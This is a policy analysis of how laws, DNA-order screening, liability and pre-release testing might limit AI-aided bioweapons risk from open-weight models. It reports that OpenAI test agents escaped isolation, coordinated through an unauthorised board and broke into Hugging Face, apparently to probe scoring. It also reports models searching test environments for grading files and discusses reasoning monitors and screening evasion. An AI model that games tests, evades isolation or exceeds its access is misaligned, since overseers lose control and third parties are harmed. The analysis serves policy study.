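ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries can't block a state bioweapons programme and so mostly have to deter it.

American police can arrest someone who is still preparing a biological attack. Developing or possessing a biological agent as a weapon is punishable by up to life imprisonment, and the law also covers attempts. But the police must first learn of the preparations, and no company can alert them when the person is using a downloaded model.

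### Whether open models help novices

How much this matters depends on whether models give useful help to people who couldn't otherwise make a weapon. Open models' results on written tests look alarming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American developer Reflection AI published with its first open-weight model, gives results for 13 open models on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models got between 48% and 61% right, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions from their own field.

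Novices also do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they can use a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use closed models such as OpenAI's o3 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. Earlier models made less difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without. The quality of their plans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

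Results from a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best closed models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the AI group tended to get further before failing. A statistical model that pooled the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

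Many people took this as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and that text conveys badly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the research groups SecureBio and RAND, disputes that reading. It examined the notebooks and chat records for one task that starts with planning on a computer. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing suitable materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded. The models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat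 of the trial might find a larger benefit.

Others had already criticised relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard. Brent and McKelvey warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that doing so may create a false sense of security, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemistry while building a bomb. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak security strategy. Building a bomb takes different skills from virology, and none of this shows that a novice with a chatbot can start a pandemic. But it does mean the 2025 trial gives little reason to feel reassured about the models of late 2026.

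All the models named in these trials were closed. The best evidence from people using open-weight models is a small experiment by Reflection AI. The company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3, but one K3 user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

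Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is fair for the typical participant, but the trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure what either model adds to an internet search. Averages are also a poor guide to this risk, because a single capable attacker is enough. On the other hand, nobody tested whether even the plan that scored 56 would work. The trial also excluded people with some laboratory training, who might get more out of a model than these participants did.

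Reflection released Beam partly because it added little to what other open models could already do. This argument is reasonable for one release, but the next developer can use it too, and can now include Beam in the comparison. A series of releases could then lead to a dangerous model even if each added only a little capability.

### Checking orders for DNA

Someone with good advice from a model still needs physical material. Many researchers buy DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence the customer sends. Before filling an order, the company can use software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. Its staff can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If the software flags the order, a specialist reviews it, and the company may ask questions, refuse the order or inform the authorities.

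Requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is probably the best form of use-based law against biological attacks. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from K3, a closed model or a textbook, and the supplier doesn't need to know which. It can stop an attack before anyone is hurt. It is also easier to enforce than rules on AI users, because far fewer companies sell DNA than use AI, and those companies have addresses and customer records. Free screening software exists, so most of the cost is staff time.

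Governments have nevertheless been slow to require screening, and no general duty to screen appears to be in force in the United States, Britain or the EU.

| | Main rule on screening | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A White House framework from 2024, which President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace in May 2025 | At most, people who spend federal research money |
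| Britain | Government guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| EU | A Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers, but only once the Parliament and the member states have adopted it and its duties apply |

The American framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. Trump's order gave the White House science office 90 days to produce a new version, and the deadline passed without one. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still urging governments to require screening from suppliers and makers of benchtop DNA printers in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Binding rules do cover some related activities, such as possessing listed pathogens and exporting certain genetic material.

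Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, and their main industry group estimates that its members hold about 80% of the world market. An attacker can look for a supplier outside the group.

Companies that screen DNA orders can still miss dangerous ones. Researchers at MIT, in coordination with the FBI, placed disguised orders for pieces of a historical pandemic virus with 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had filled them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past widely used screening software. After an update by its makers, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. In a simulation by Reflection AI, in which no DNA was ordered, open models could also partly evade screening.

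The Microsoft result is fairly encouraging, because suppliers can install an update within weeks, whereas a developer can't repair weights that people have already downloaded. A legal duty to check orders would help most where companies do so carelessly or not at all. Regulators could find such companies cheaply by placing test orders, as the MIT researchers did, without waiting for a complaint. But national laws wouldn't cover suppliers in countries that haven't passed one, state laboratories, or people who already work with dangerous samples, as Ivins did.

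### An attack that nobody ordered

Criminal law and DNA screening are both aimed at people who want to do harm, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't seem to have involved such a person. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, programs in which a model pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face repelled them partly by using open-weight models.

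Laws against hacking generally punish people who intentionally access computers without permission, so they fit this case badly, and a civil lawsuit fits it better. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleged, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI is a convenient defendant because it trained the models, ran the agents, held the records and has its headquarters in California.

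When weights are downloaded, different companies can hold these roles. Suppose the hypothetical software maker in Munich runs several hundred agents on Kimi K3 to look for flaws in its own products, and the agents break into an American supplier's network. Moonshot trained the model, but the Munich company is the operator because it runs the agents and decides what they can do. It would be easier to identify than a criminal hacker, because it has no reason to hide and the attack comes from a server in its name. Duties on operators could therefore be more effective here than against criminals.

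In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) describes what such duties might cover. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, and has long supported open software. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command works only if people have given the agent the necessary access. The law could require operators to restrict that access, isolate agents from other systems, limit how fast they act, keep logs, make actions reversible and have a person approve the risky ones.

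Rules like these would prevent many ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. They would be less reliable against failures like the one in July, when OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but failed, even though it presumably understands its models better than any customer could. Human approval would also be difficult at that scale. If 1,200 agents each took one action a minute and a reviewer needed ten seconds per action, the operator would need 200 reviewers working without a break. In practice, software would have to choose which actions people review.

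Operators could also have a second model read the agents' reasoning and raise an alarm. Downloaded weights help here because the operator can see all the reasoning a model writes, while providers of closed models often show customers only a summary. But the method works better on some models than on others. Reflection AI tested how well a monitor could tell when a model had followed a planted answer because an authority had supposedly endorsed it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the monitor scored about 0.9 with Beam and 0.5 to 0.6 with GLM-5.3-Flash. With both models, it did poorly at detecting when they had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user.

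During one of its biology tests, Reflection also noticed that Beam and another open model, Inkling 1T, searched their test environment for files related to grading but found nothing useful. This is far milder than breaking into another company, but the aim resembles the one METR attributed to OpenAI's agents. A small business that downloads such a model is unlikely to run tests that would reveal this behavior.

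#### Who would pay

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In a case like the July break-in, OpenAI would be liable. In the Munich example, Moonshot presumably would be, although it had no part in setting up the agents. An American court could rule against Moonshot, but the supplier might struggle to collect money from a company in Beijing. If the Munich company had fine-tuned K3, it might count as a developer too, depending on how the final text defines the term.

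The supplier could instead sue the Munich company for negligence, but it would probably lose if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. A legislature could make operators liable regardless of fault, as courts do with explosives, and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to check how their customers run agents. This could work well for a break-in that costs a few million euros. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe, and a hobbyist running an agent on a gaming computer probably wouldn't buy a policy.

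### Supervising companies, testing models or allowing release

Several proposals would have governments intervene earlier, at the developer stage. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on use are poorly suited to deception and misalignment, because these traits arise in training and users can rarely detect them. The user may even be the victim, for instance if a model blackmails them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would supervise large developers as companies and suggest, as an example, covering those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

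They prefer this to rules triggered by a model's training computation, which they expect to become outdated quickly. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, but a bill that California considered in 2024 would almost certainly not have covered it. Supervising the company also covers risks that don't come from a model itself, such as a badly vetted employee or a stolen algorithm. The July break-in supports their case, since a supervisor could have examined how OpenAI isolated its agents before the company had anything to release.

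In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He rejected a blanket ban on open weights and wanted the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He is particularly worried about biology because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences take years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports accusations, including from the White House adviser David Sacks, that the company uses safety to defend its closed-model business. The proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models, although a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one.

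For open weights, such tests would have to include deliberate attempts to make the model more dangerous. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this in August 2025 with its open model, gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the model still underperformed OpenAI's closed model o3. A developer that got a more worrying result could keep the weights private. Anthropic's June framework also suggests that an agency might restrict access to models already in use, but that works only while somebody controls the copies.

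Buytaert would allow publication by default and let a government block it only on extraordinary evidence. The government would have to show that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already make it, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just shift access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he expected that one eventually would.

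This standard protects developers from speculative fears, but good evidence takes time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it six months later. Open models now trail closed ones by about four months. If a trial that slow showed a closed model to be dangerous, an equally capable open model might already be public. Buytaert's test would work better if governments accepted quicker and less certain evidence for the worst harms.

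#### When the developer is abroad

All three proposals need authority over the developer. A banking regulator can stop a foreign bank from taking deposits by refusing it a licence, but Moonshot needs no licence to offer its weights for download. The spending thresholds leave another gap, because a developer that trains strong models cheaply may fall below them. Anthropic's framework has the same weakness, since it covers only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

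Kimi K3 was tested without such authority. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, according to TechInformed. K3's modest results gave little reason to stop the release, but neither institute could have stopped it. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that even for American developers, review before release is voluntary under an executive order of 2 June. The EU's AI Act does require testing of models with systemic risk, but the European Commission has little leverage over a company that sells almost nothing in Europe.

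Buytaert's second condition makes the release of comparable models abroad a reason to allow release at home. As long as Chinese developers publish comparable models, blocking an American or European one will seldom reduce the danger much. Chinese officials could say the same about American models such as Beam. Each government could then reasonably conclude that stopping its own developers is pointless, even if both would prefer that neither country's developers release such models.

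Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. This is plausible, since a pandemic would spread across borders. Until there is an agreement, a country can test foreign models as they appear and use the results to update its DNA screening. Anthropic's framework also recommends monitoring for unknown pathogens and stockpiling respirators for essential workers. These measures don't depend on a foreign developer's cooperation or on knowing which model an attacker used, but they take years to put in place.
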